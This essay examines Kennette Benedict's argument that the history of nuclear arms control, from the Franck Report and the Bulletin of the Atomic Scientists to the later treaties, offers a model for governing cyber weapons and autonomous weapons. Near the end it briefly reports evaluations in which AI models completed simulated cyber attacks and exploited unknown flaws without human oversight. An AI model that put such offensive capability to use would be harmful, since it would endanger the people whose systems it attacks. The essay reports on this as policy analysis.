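# Kennette Benedict on nuclear arms control as a model for governing emerging technologies

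## Who is Kennette Benedict, and what did she learn from the atomic scientists?

Nuclear arms control means agreed limits on making, testing, holding or using nuclear weapons, short of abolishing them. Governments negotiated those limits, but scientists and citizens campaigned for them from 1945. People who worry about newer technologies often use the nuclear analogy, taking that history as a guide to governing them. Kennette Benedict, an American political scientist, uses the analogy to argue that dangerous technologies come under control when scientists warn openly, citizens know enough to take part, and governments keep negotiating. She took much of this argument from the scientists who built the first atomic bomb and then tried to remove it from national control.

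Benedict earned her doctorate in political science at Stanford in 1980, studied how organisations and juries reach decisions, and taught at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. In 1987 the MacArthur Foundation, a large private funder in Chicago, hired her into its program on international peace and security, which she directed from 1991 to 2005. Her first supervisor there was Ruth Adams, who had twice edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that veterans of the bomb project founded in 1945, so Benedict learned its history from someone who had taken part in it. From October 2005 to February 2015 she ran the *Bulletin* as executive director and publisher. In *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (Mecklin 2025), she told its editor, John Mecklin, that she made the move because she had seen too much expertise "locked up in universities". Since then she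 has been the magazine's senior adviser and has taught public policy at the University of Chicago.

Benedict tells the atomic scientists' story most fully in *Kennette Benedict's Interview*, a November 2016 oral history from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. She spoke from memory and got some details wrong, and a few of the errors affect what we can learn from the story.

### The Franck Report

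The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, the "Met Lab", did early design work for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program to build the bomb. By the spring of 1945 its part was nearly finished. On June 2 its director, Arthur Compton, briefed the staff on the findings of the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson and had just recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The briefing set off "a flurry of activity", according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Seven Met Lab scientists under James Franck, a refugee from Germany, finished a reply on June 11. Eugene Rabinowitch, later the *Bulletin*'s founding editor, wrote most of it.

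Benedict wrongly says that the president had asked for the report. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) recounts in *Not just Oppenheimer* that Compton only allowed Franck to organise a study. The correction rather helps her case, since a group that speaks up on its own initiative is a better example of citizenship than one answering a presidential request.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that three ways of protecting the United States from nuclear attack were inadequate. Secrecy would work for a few years at most, because British, French, German and Soviet physicists already understood the basic facts. Cornering the world's uranium would fail, since a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had its own ore. Building more and better bombs than anyone else would not help much, because a larger stockpile does not stop a surprise attack on crowded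 cities. The remaining options were an international agreement or, if none could be reached, dispersing American cities and industry across the continent. The committee thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The committee feared that a surprise atomic attack would destroy the trust an agreement would need. Few would believe a country that secretly built such a weapon, suddenly used it, and then proposed to ban it. The committee urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. Benedict remembers the intended audience as including Japanese officials, who would see what their country faced. In the committee's report, the spectators are the future parties to an agreement, and the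 main purpose is to make control possible after the war. The committee did not rule out dropping the bomb on Japan later, provided that the United Nations and the American public approved.

Benedict leaves out one piece of the report's advice. If international control looked hopeless, the committee wrote, the United States should put off even the demonstration, so that rivals would join the race late and "on the basis of guesswork". That would have meant keeping the secret for longer, which is awkward advice in a founding text of open warning.

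None of it changed the decision. On June 12 Franck took the report to Washington, where one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in *The Franck Report* (2017), considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the document, so Benedict's belief that it reached President Truman's desk goes beyond the evidence. In a cover note, Compton objected that Franck's committee had ignored the lives that using the bomb might save, and added that without such use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. Compton and three other senior scientists then told Stimson's committee that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Von Hippel points out that the committee had asked them only what would make Japan surrender, not what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack.

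Benedict nonetheless dates the American citizen-scientist movement from this report because, she says, its signers saw that they had to speak both to those in power and to ordinary citizens, who needed to know what their government was doing in their name. The report plainly shows that they felt a duty to speak to those in power. The committee called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind knew nothing. A duty to warn the public is harder to find in the report, which was a secret document in six copies, addressed to Stimson's committee. Rabinowitch and the physicist John Simpson (whom Benedict wrongly counts among the signers) argued for that duty in *Life* magazine that October, and the *Bulletin* printed a censored version of the report only in May 1946.

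The story could also start with Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who warned Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 of an arms race. But Bohr was a famous man lobbying leaders in private, while the Chicago scientists acted as a group, which was new to their profession. An American scientist recalled in *Co-operation or Chaos?*, in March 1946, that his colleagues had until then stayed "aloof from any sort of political organisation". The Chicago scientists' report also contained most of the later program. According to Smith (1965), in *A peril and a hope*, a history of the scientists' movement of 1945 to 1947, the campaigners stressed that nobody could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no effective defence against it existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. Franck's committee had said much the same before the first test, so Benedict's date is a fair one for the movement's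 ideas, although the public campaign began in the autumn of 1945.

### The *Bulletin*, the Clock and international control

After the war, many of the people who had built the bomb returned to Chicago, and Benedict describes people on campus arguing around the clock. The university's president, Robert Hutchins, put up $1,000 of his own money and $9,000 of the university's for a conference on the bomb's consequences and for a newsletter, the *Bulletin*. Benedict concedes that the conference was international mostly in name, but economists and sociologists came as well as physicists, and the newsletter kept the same mix of fields.

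By 1947 the Bulletin's editors wanted a magazine that the general public would read. They had almost no money, so they asked Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to one of the physicists, to design a cover. She drew the last quarter of a clock face and set the hand at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good there. Benedict says nobody at first meant to move the hand. The scientists held that the world would remain in danger as long as atomic energy stayed outside international control, and a fixed hand was enough to express that. Someone moved it forward in 1949, after the Soviet test, but Benedict says the record does not show who. The hand stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons, and at seventeen in 1991.

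International control meant putting atomic energy under an international body instead of national governments. Franck's committee had outlined two ways to do this. Inspectors living at the mines could ration uranium ore so tightly that no nation could separate enough material for bombs, though this would also mean giving up nuclear power. Or nations could produce freely while an agency tracked every pound of uranium. Either way, the committee wanted verification, a means of checking that parties are keeping an agreement. "No paper agreement can be sufficient," they wrote. The idea of international control had wide support. In a second interview, London Bubble's *After Hiroshima research interview* (2018), which she gave in September 2015, Benedict notes that even Edward Teller, later the leading champion of the hydrogen bomb, called for it in the *Bulletin* and used the words "world government".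 The American government's own version, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed, and Benedict now thinks the hopes of those years may have been somewhat naive.

When Benedict took over the *Bulletin*, she treated the Doomsday Clock as the magazine's best way to reach people who would never read a technical article. In January 2007 she reset it at a joint event in London and Washington, with Stephen Hawking taking part, and added climate change to the dangers it represents. Some board members and the *Chicago Tribune* objected that this diluted the message. She answered, in her conversation with Mecklin, that the founders had written about every sort of technology and its possible harms, so she was recovering their purpose. A year later she split the board in two and left a panel of scientists and security experts to set the Clock. Her interest in applying nuclear experience to other technologies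 began with reading the magazine's first issues.

### What scientists owe the public

Benedict holds that scientists know better than anyone what a new weapon will do. In her view, this obliges them to tell officials and the public, but gives them no right to decide what governments do with the weapon. Franck and colleagues had made the same distinction when they wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". The historians Wilson and Kaiser (2015) describe the magazine's tradition in similar terms in *American scientists as public citizens*, writing of contributors who "expressed their public citizenship" by bringing out the political side of science.

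The line is less firm than it sounds. Physicists are qualified to say how many square miles a bomb will flatten, but Franck's committee also had a good deal to say about whether a surprise attack would damage relations with Moscow. That was political advice, and colleagues with the same training advised the opposite. Benedict's principle can support physicists' claim to be heard on the bomb's effects, but their opinions on what to do about those effects have to compete with everyone else's.

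Teller later rejected the demanding part of the principle. He thought a scientist's job is to discover how nature works, and that the moral questions about weapons lie outside it. Scoop's *I Told You So. You Damned Fools* contrasts this view with Einstein's. Teller and Benedict agree that scientists should not make the decisions, but they disagree about whether someone who has seen the danger first may stay silent. Her answer depends on the fact that in 1945 hardly anyone outside the project could have given the warning.

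A warning also has to reach people who can act on it, and Benedict describes three organisations that shared this work. In the *Bulletin*, scientists argued in print and kept the public informed. The Federation of American Scientists, which began in 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, set up in Washington and produced policy analysis for Congress. The Council for a Livable World worked on elections. Its founder, Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's seven-person committee, reasoned that controlling the bomb would take treaties, which need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so the practical course was to help elect sympathetic senators. Benedict places the Council's founding in 1954, but Penn Libraries' *Council for a Livable World* gives 1962, which makes it a late addition to the movement. The three organisations were never strictly separate. Ruth Adams of the *Bulletin* and Daniel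 Singer of the Federation both sat on the Council's first board, according to the Council for Livable World's *It's our birthday! 30 facts you might not know about the Council* (2020).

The Federation won the movement's clearest early success. In 1945 the War Department drafted a bill that the younger scientists feared would put even academic nuclear research under military secrecy. They sent delegates to Washington, opened an office within a month and found congressmen and reporters eager to meet them. By the end of the year the bill had stalled, and an alternative emerged that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Von Hippel adds that the younger scientists prevailed even though their seniors Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had signed a letter urging Congress to pass the original bill.

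### Openness about consequences and about construction

Benedict tells a story about how much the public should know, which she heard from James Cronin, a Nobel laureate in physics at Chicago. The *Bulletin*'s board once debated whether to publish the design of an atomic bomb. She says it had the chance in the early 1970s and declined. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, went ahead, and some of the scientists thought that was a mistake.

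The date is doubtful, because the *Progressive* affair took place in 1979 and concerned the hydrogen bomb. The story is second-hand, and the board's debate may have come earlier and been about something else. The later case is well documented. The magazine had hired Sam Day, who had edited the *Bulletin* until 1978, and its own editor explained in a talk recorded by MPR (1979) that they had set out to examine secrecy in the weapons program. The Department of Energy sued, and for six months a court order blocked an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Physicists took both sides. Morland relates in *The 1979 Bethe – Kidder Correspondence* that the judge cited an affidavit from Hans Bethe in favour of restraint, while Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, became the star witness for publication. The magazine eventually won and printed the article.

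Benedict draws no rule from this, and she admits that she cannot tell how much the founders wanted the public to know about the bomb's inner workings. But her account implies that citizens judging nuclear policy need to know what a bomb does to a city, how many bombs exist and who can order their use. Knowing how to assemble one would help them little and may help a hostile government a lot. The *Progressive*'s editors would have answered that officials can extend the secrecy of designs to matters the public does need to judge. The boundary between what should be public and what should be secret also changes over time. When Washington searched in 1949 for whoever had given away the bomb, the scientists replied that the key secret was that such a weapon could be made at all, and that Hiroshima had revealed it.

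### Why the scientists went home

Benedict acknowledges that the government ignored the movement's first warning and that the scientists were never united. She adds that individual scientists were themselves conflicted. Robert Wilson, a young physicist at Los Alamos, fell into a depression after Hiroshima and gave up weapons work for good. Enrico Fermi mostly kept away from policy. Teller had argued for world government but wanted to race the Soviets once they had the bomb.

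Benedict says that around 1949 and 1950 many of the campaigners concluded that politics was full-time work and that they would rather do research. They told the public, in effect, that the decisions were now up to citizens. Von Hippel dates the decline earlier, to soon after the fight over civilian control, when public interest subsided and the scientists returned to research and teaching. He also attributes the decline to political pressure. After Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to passing the bomb's design to Moscow, the FBI heavily monitored scientists who favoured agreements with the Soviet Union, and the Federation withered until 1970. Benedict says little about this in the 2016 account, but in the London Bubble interview she describes FBI agents trailing scientists, university loyalty oaths and the wrecking of Oppenheimer's career. The scientists therefore withdrew partly by choice and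 partly under pressure. A few stayed involved, including Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who spent much of his working life on talks with Soviet scientists and who, in Benedict's opinion, might otherwise have won a Nobel Prize.

Her last reservation comes from climate science. Researchers who wrote about warming in the 1950s and 1960s, some of them in the *Bulletin*, expected people to understand the evidence and act on it. She says it took these researchers years to see that they also had to explain the science in terms people could follow. They looked to the atomic scientists as a model, and those who entered the public argument were often attacked for it. That treatment, she told London Bubble, helps explain why so many scientists prefer to advise governments from the inside. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Rachel Bronson's Interview*, Benedict's successor at the magazine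 adds that the public revered scientists in the 1940s, while many people today doubt them on climate, though they still trust them on nuclear weapons. If Bronson is right, the atomic scientists owed some of the attention they received in 1945 to a prestige that experts on another technology may not have.

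## Why does she think control of nuclear weapons depends on citizens?

Benedict thinks citizens never got to make the decisions that the atomic scientists left to them on returning to research. She explained why in a 2016 essay for Ploughshares, a foundation that funds work to reduce nuclear dangers, and in another in 2019, when she was on its board. In the later essay, she traces the argument to her own experience. She started out in the women's movement, which expected everyone to have a say, and then studied democratic theory. When she asked about nuclear weapons, experts with security clearances told her that she would understand if she knew what they knew, but they could not tell her.

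### How speed and secrecy shut the public out

Benedict's argument starts from deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that a surprise attack would destroy its missiles on the ground, so each kept them ready to launch before the enemy's landed. An intercontinental missile arrives in about thirty minutes, which is too little time for Congress to debate a war and barely enough for a president to consult the cabinet. The president therefore has sole authority, meaning the power to order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, even if that launch would start a nuclear war.

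Secrecy then keeps others from judging the policy. Officials failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union and went on to withhold information about nuclear war plans from Americans. Benedict writes that Soviet officials ended up knowing more about American nuclear forces than American citizens did. Members of Congress also cannot oversee a weapon properly if they cannot find out what it is for.

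She argues that the gravest decision a government can make is therefore made without democratic consent. As she reads the founders, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war because the people who will bear the burden of a war should have a say in it. She calls a president who can bypass that check a tyrant, and in remarks that Nuclear Watch New Mexico quotes, she describes the United States as "a thermonuclear monarchy", echoing the title of a book by Elaine Scarry. She thinks electing the president does not solve the problem, because individuals fall ill, become corrupt or judge badly, which is why the Constitution divides power.

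Benedict draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who contrasted democracy with guardianship, or rule by a minority that claims to be uniquely qualified. In a *Bulletin* column that Foreign Policy In Focus quotes at length, she concludes that Americans live under guardianship where nuclear weapons are concerned. Dahl accepted that voters delegate complicated matters to experts, but he thought that unless voters know enough to set the terms, they have given control away. This is why Benedict cares so much about published information. As early as 2011, she insisted that ordinary citizens can know enough about nuclear weapons to decide intelligently.

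Benedict argues that the government should lower launch readiness, if necessary by taking warheads off missiles, so that nobody has to decide within minutes whether to launch. She also wants it to publish the size and readiness of the arsenal, its war plans, its potential targets and the likely effects of striking them. She thinks legislators and outside groups should help write the nuclear posture review, the document in which an administration sets out when it might use nuclear weapons. To restore Congress's say over starting a nuclear war, she supports a bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu that would bar the president from launching nuclear weapons without a declaration of war, except in response to a nuclear attack.

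Her 2019 essay also calls for slower work outside government. She wants universities and the press to support independent experts and former insiders, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who reveal what officials keep from the public. In her view, candidates at every level, including city elections, should have to answer questions about nuclear weapons, schools and museums should teach the subject, and Americans should seek allies among citizens of other nuclear-armed states.

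Benedict attributes the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons to the thirty minutes available for retaliation. The Markey–Lieu bill does not address this problem, because it restricts only first use and leaves retaliation to the president. Of the remedies she proposes, only lowering the weapons' readiness would give a president under attack more time.

### The case for secrecy and sole authority

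Defenders of sole authority can reply that letting one elected leader decide quickly is more democratic than leaving unelected people to decide later. Van Buuren sets out their reasoning in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), which tries to separate the limits that nuclear weapons impose on democracy from those that governments choose. Submarines would survive a surprise attack and could fire back weeks later, but the elected leaders entitled to give the order might all be dead within minutes. A government that cannot decide quickly must therefore authorise someone in advance. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, and France appears to have a secret provision for passing the power to an unnamed official in the provinces.

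The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons also predates the missiles. After Nagasaki, Truman ordered his commanders not to drop any more atomic bombs without his express approval, which put an elected civilian in charge of a weapon the military had been treating as its own. Benedict's account of speed is a better explanation of why this arrangement lasted than of how it began.

Secrecy can also be defended, because it can keep other countries from learning to build bombs and enemies from learning how to destroy the ones a country has. It also protects the threat that deterrence depends on. A president who admitted that he would never retaliate might invite an attack, so neither presidents nor candidates can tell voters when, if ever, they would use the weapons. Van Buuren concludes that voters who want the weapons to deter attacks but never to be used cannot know whom to vote for.

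The need for speed and secrecy does not justify everything governments have used it to defend. Van Buuren points out that only retaliation is urgent. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is long enough to consult at least a few legislators. India even plans to delay retaliation until its government has had time to reassemble. Voters can ask what a submarine costs without knowing where it is, but American officials have understated costs and denied accidents, and nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public.

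Benedict's case is therefore strong on first use and on publishing most of the information she wants released, though publishing war plans and targets is harder to justify. Her case is weaker on retaliation. Taking warheads off missiles would slow a launch in peacetime, but in a crisis each side would have a reason to put its warheads back before the other did, and that race could start a war.

In *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, van Buuren argues that because a handful of people can fight a nuclear war, the public cannot stop one by refusing to enlist, and that afterwards there may be no courts or elections left to hold anyone responsible. The victims would include people with no vote in any nuclear-armed state. Van Buuren estimates that even if every American and Russian voted, only about 6 percent of humanity would have had a say. Benedict promised in 2016 that more openness and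 participation would certainly restore democratic institutions. If van Buuren is right, those reforms would help, but fully solving the problem would require disarmament.

### Did protest produce the treaties?

Benedict cites three campaigns as evidence that citizens can change nuclear policy. The earliest began in the 1950s, when doctors found strontium-90, a radioactive product of bomb tests, in babies' teeth and mothers' milk. In 1961 some 50,000 women organised as Women Strike for Peace. Benedict writes that the energy of these women, and of students who joined the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, "resulted in the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty". In *'All Countries Have a Stake'*, an interview by Ju, she makes the smaller claim that protests helped bring about part of the treaty.

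The smaller claim is easier to defend. Talks on a test ban began in 1958 and succeeded within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had brought Kennedy and Khrushchev close to war and given both a reason to show that they could agree on something. Both also stood to gain from a ban that made it harder for other countries to develop a bomb. The crisis and these shared interests explain the timing better than protest does, since the protests had gone on for years.

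Protest helps explain what the treaty covered. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which spread fallout, but allowed them underground. The negotiators could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so protest was not the only influence. But the treaty largely removed the danger that had alarmed parents, while both governments went on testing and building weapons for decades.

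The Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s wanted the two superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Benedict cites a New York demonstration of almost a million people in June 1982, surveys in which 71 percent of Americans favoured a freeze, and a House resolution that passed by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983. The historian Lawrence Wittner shows in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that support reached well beyond peace groups to religious, professional and labour organisations, and that the Democrats put a freeze in their presidential platform. The White House was worried enough to set up a group in 1982 to counter the movement's influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*.

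The 71 percent support for a freeze did not amount to support for whatever treaty might follow. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), which criticized the movement, argued that two decades of polls showed Americans opposing any agreement that left their country inferior or relied on the other side to police itself. People can favor a freeze and still oppose such agreements. Benedict expects that a public that fully understood nuclear war would want a much smaller role for the weapons, but informed citizens might still want parity with Russia.

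Reagan never accepted the freeze, and new American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983. Yet in 1987 he and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 the START I treaty cut the two countries' long-range arsenals. President George H. W. Bush credited American strength and boasted in 1992 that his side had not listened to "the nuclear freeze crowd". In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner rejects this explanation and notes that Gorbachev and two of his senior advisers denied that American military power had intimidated them.

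The best evidence for the influence of protest is the "zero option", Reagan's offer in November 1981 to cancel the planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union gave up its own. According to History News Network, Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor that evening that the idea had come from her movement's banners. The administration took up the slogan to weaken the protesters, but six years later the INF Treaty put much the same bargain into law. Few campaigners saw the treaty as a result of their protests. A speaker at a German Green Party conference after the treaty recalled in The Nation that it confused many delegates, because they had lost their fight against the missiles in 1983.

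But the zero option could become a treaty only if Moscow accepted it. Moscow refused while the marches were at their largest, and agreed under Gorbachev, after the Freeze had faded. According to *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), Gorbachev mattered most, and Reagan mattered more for his wish to abolish nuclear weapons than for his arms buildup. That undercuts Bush's boast, but it also limits how much credit the protesters can take. They supplied some of the terms, but it took a change of leader in Moscow to get an agreement. Benedict's claim that the campaign helped end the Cold War goes further than this evidence supports.

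Her most recent case is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which began working in 2007 with governments that had no nuclear weapons. At conferences, scientists, doctors and relief agencies explained what a nuclear war would do to the climate, to food and to poor economies far from the fighting. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The link between campaign and treaty is clearer here than in her other cases, but the nuclear-armed states rejected the treaty, and it has not removed any warheads. Benedict hopes that people will be able to call the weapons illegal, as campaigners did with land mines. Across all three cases, the campaigners' influence is easiest to trace where the nuclear powers gave up least.

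She also credits diplomacy. She told Ju that almost constant talks between Washington and Moscow since 1946 led to the 1963 treaty. She traces the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the later bans on biological and chemical weapons to scientists, lawyers and political leaders meeting "behind the scenes". The historian Stephan Kieninger supports her on the 1980s, describing how George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, used continuous negotiation to build trust between Reagan and Gorbachev.

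Private talks among experts seem to conflict with Benedict's argument against leaving nuclear policy to experts. Benedict does not say so, but the two may be compatible because public pressure makes leaders want an agreement, while standing talks mean that someone has one ready.

Benedict says the United States and Russia went from almost 70,000 warheads to about 15,000 in twenty years. The peak came in the mid-1980s, so the reduction took closer to thirty years, but its scale is not in doubt. Treaties were only part of the cause. In 1991, Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or verification.

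### Nuclear arms control in late 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. Trump declined, and his secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later, the two governments were not talking, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

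On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen for eighty minutes. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient". He points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. This is a problem for Benedict's advice to keep talking, because regular meetings achieve little if the governments do not want limits.

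The nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook. Russia and the United States owned almost 86 percent of them, or roughly 10,500. The total has kept falling since Benedict gave her figure, but only because these two countries are still dismantling retired warheads, as Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces*. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. China has about 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country.

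Governments have also moved away from the remedies Benedict proposed. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads remain on high alert. Britain stopped publishing the size of its arsenal in 2021, and France announced in March 2026 that it would do the same. The end of New START also stopped the official data releases that Washington and Moscow made under it. In May, a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a document for the third time in a row.

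Benedict's theory can account for the collapse of arms control. No movement on the scale of the Freeze pressed for a new treaty, the negotiators stopped meeting, and the limits lapsed. But a theory of national interest can account for it equally well, since China's buildup and the war in Ukraine have made the great powers less willing to accept limits. Even so, the two countries did agree to hold fewer weapons despite distrusting each other, and they have not replaced most of the warheads they have scrapped since the 1980s. Nuclear arms control is now a better model for reaching agreements on other technologies than for keeping them.

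## Does the nuclear analogy hold for cyber weapons, robots and biotechnology?

Benedict applied the nuclear analogy most directly in a *Bulletin* column in June 2012. Two weeks earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that President Obama was behind a growing series of attacks on Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The attackers used cyber weapons, software made to damage or disrupt an adversary's computers or the equipment they run. The best known, Stuxnet, wrecked centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. According to Fox News, Benedict called the parallels with the invention and first use of the atomic bomb "eerie".

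### Stuxnet and Hiroshima

Benedict saw the same race to get a weapon before anyone else, and the same pressure from political leaders on scientists to invent things whose consequences nobody understood well. In both cases, she wrote, scientists had warned of the dangers, and governments had used the weapons anyway, without warning or public discussion. She also found it ironic that the United States would begin "a new age of mass destruction" with attacks meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

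Others had already compared cyber weapons to nuclear weapons. In 2010 a columnist in SC Magazine discussed Stuxnet alongside the petition in which Szilard and other Manhattan Project scientists asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published surrender terms. Obama apparently saw the parallel too. Ralph Langner, an engineer who analyzed Stuxnet, quotes a press report that the president knew he was entering new territory, much as his predecessors had with atomic weapons. If so, Obama went ahead with Stuxnet even though he understood the precedent, and a louder warning from scientists might not have changed his mind.

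Some of Benedict's parallels fit better than others. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, but the Stuxnet attacks on Iran were sabotage, and no publicly known rival was about to do the same thing first. Szilard and Einstein had urged Roosevelt to look into the bomb in 1939, so politicians did not think of it on their own. The parallel between the weapons' poorly understood consequences is closer, though software adds a danger that the bomb lacked. Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb was possible, but not how to make one. Stuxnet spread to tens of thousands of computers, many of them outside Iran, and anyone who found a copy could study how it worked.

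Benedict's strongest parallel is the lack of public debate. Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima within a day, but Americans learned of their government's part in Stuxnet from a newspaper, two years after private security researchers discovered the software. She sees some reason for hope in those researchers, because security companies now find cyber weapons and publish what they learn, whereas in 1945 hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project could have warned the public.

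### Can governments deter or limit cyber attacks?

Benedict's phrase "mass destruction" has proved less accurate. In *The flawed analogy between nuclear and cyber deterrence*, published in the *Bulletin*, Patrick Cirenza (2016) pointed out that Stuxnet had damaged only about a thousand centrifuges and that no cyber attack was generally thought to have killed anyone directly.

Cirenza was arguing against officials such as John Kerry, who had called cyber weapons the modern equivalent of nuclear ones, and against a Pentagon strategy that relied on Cold War-style deterrence. He wrote that deterrence needs a weapon that is certain to do terrible damage, as a nuclear warhead is. A cyber weapon depends on a particular weakness in the target's defences, so a software update can make it useless overnight. Even if it gets in, it may do nothing or spread far beyond its target. A government that threatens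 massive cyber retaliation cannot be sure of carrying it out, and its enemy knows this.

Most of Cirenza's argument does not count against Benedict's column, because she compared how governments decided to build and use nuclear and cyber weapons, while he compared how well the weapons deter. He supports her on one point. He thought nuclear deterrence had become stable partly because officials, academics and think tanks had debated it at length, and he found the public debate about cyber weapons weak, partly because it had so little contact with the classified one.

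Other sceptics say that nobody could verify limits on cyber weapons. John Maurer replied in *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (The National Interest, 2018) that limits on nuclear weapons once looked just as hard to verify. In 1946 American planners thought that only an authority above governments, controlling uranium from the mine onwards, could catch cheats, and Moscow would not accept one. Detection methods then improved, and in 1949 American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet test. In 1958 American and Soviet scientists concluded that seismic sensors could flag suspicious tremors, so that inspectors could visit those places instead of searching a continent. Satellites let the United States follow the deployment of Soviet weapons. By the time North Korea began testing bombs, other countries could detect the explosions from abroad.

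Maurer is right that nobody should rule out cyber arms control merely because it looks impossible now, but cyber weapons are harder to detect than nuclear ones. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and satellites can see a missile silo even if a government is secretive. A cyber weapon is a file, so inspectors would have to search a country's most secret computers to find it. If they described it to other governments, those governments could repair the flaw it exploits and make it useless. The 1963 test ban suggests a more modest approach, since its negotiators banned only the tests they could detect. Governments could likewise agree not to attack hospitals or power grids, where the harm is hard to hide. They would not need to count each other's cyber weapons, but they would still have to establish who was behind an attack.

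AI is now lowering the skill that such attacks require. In 2016 Cirenza thought that only the most technically competent states could use cyber weapons to strategic effect, but feared that thousands or even millions of people might eventually be able to. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It was the second model to do so, which the institute took as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's later Astra model could, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra found two such flaws and used them in an attack.

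A real network with alert staff may be harder to break into than a test system. But if hacking skill keeps spreading, treaties will have trouble containing it. Cold War treaties could work between two governments because those two owned nearly all the weapons. An agreement among a few governments would do much less to prevent attacks that criminals could carry out with an AI model.

### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

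Benedict does not appear to have written a column or given a talk about robots or biotechnology, but under her the *Bulletin* published other writers who compared robots with nuclear weapons. In *Stopping killer robots*, the physicist Mark Gubrud (2014) called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. He complained that people were recycling Cold War arguments to justify a robot arms race. Because the weapons could be effective in battle, he expected the major powers to consider a ban only under heavy pressure from civil society. Benedict gives a similar account of how treaties come about. Gubrud (2013) had also argued that campaigners need only show that the weapons threaten global security in a way that arms control could address, not that they already break the laws of war.

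Emma Hansen (2014), in *From nuclear bombs to killer robots*, argued that governments should ban killer robots before anyone used them, while no emergency seemed to require them. Americans had accepted nuclear weapons and armed drones before thinking much about the consequences, because they first met nuclear weapons as the bombs that had won World War II and armed drones in the alarm after the attacks of September 11, 2001. She called such a ban an experiment, but governments had already agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them.

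In 2015 scientists gave the sort of early public warning that Benedict admires. Some 1,500 researchers in AI, robotics and technology signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that attack without meaningful human control, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Frank Sauer reported in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016) that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the next year. The signers included Stephen Hawking, who had helped Benedict present the Doomsday Clock in 2007. Scientific American noted that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell did not issue their letter on nuclear weapons until ten years after Hiroshima.

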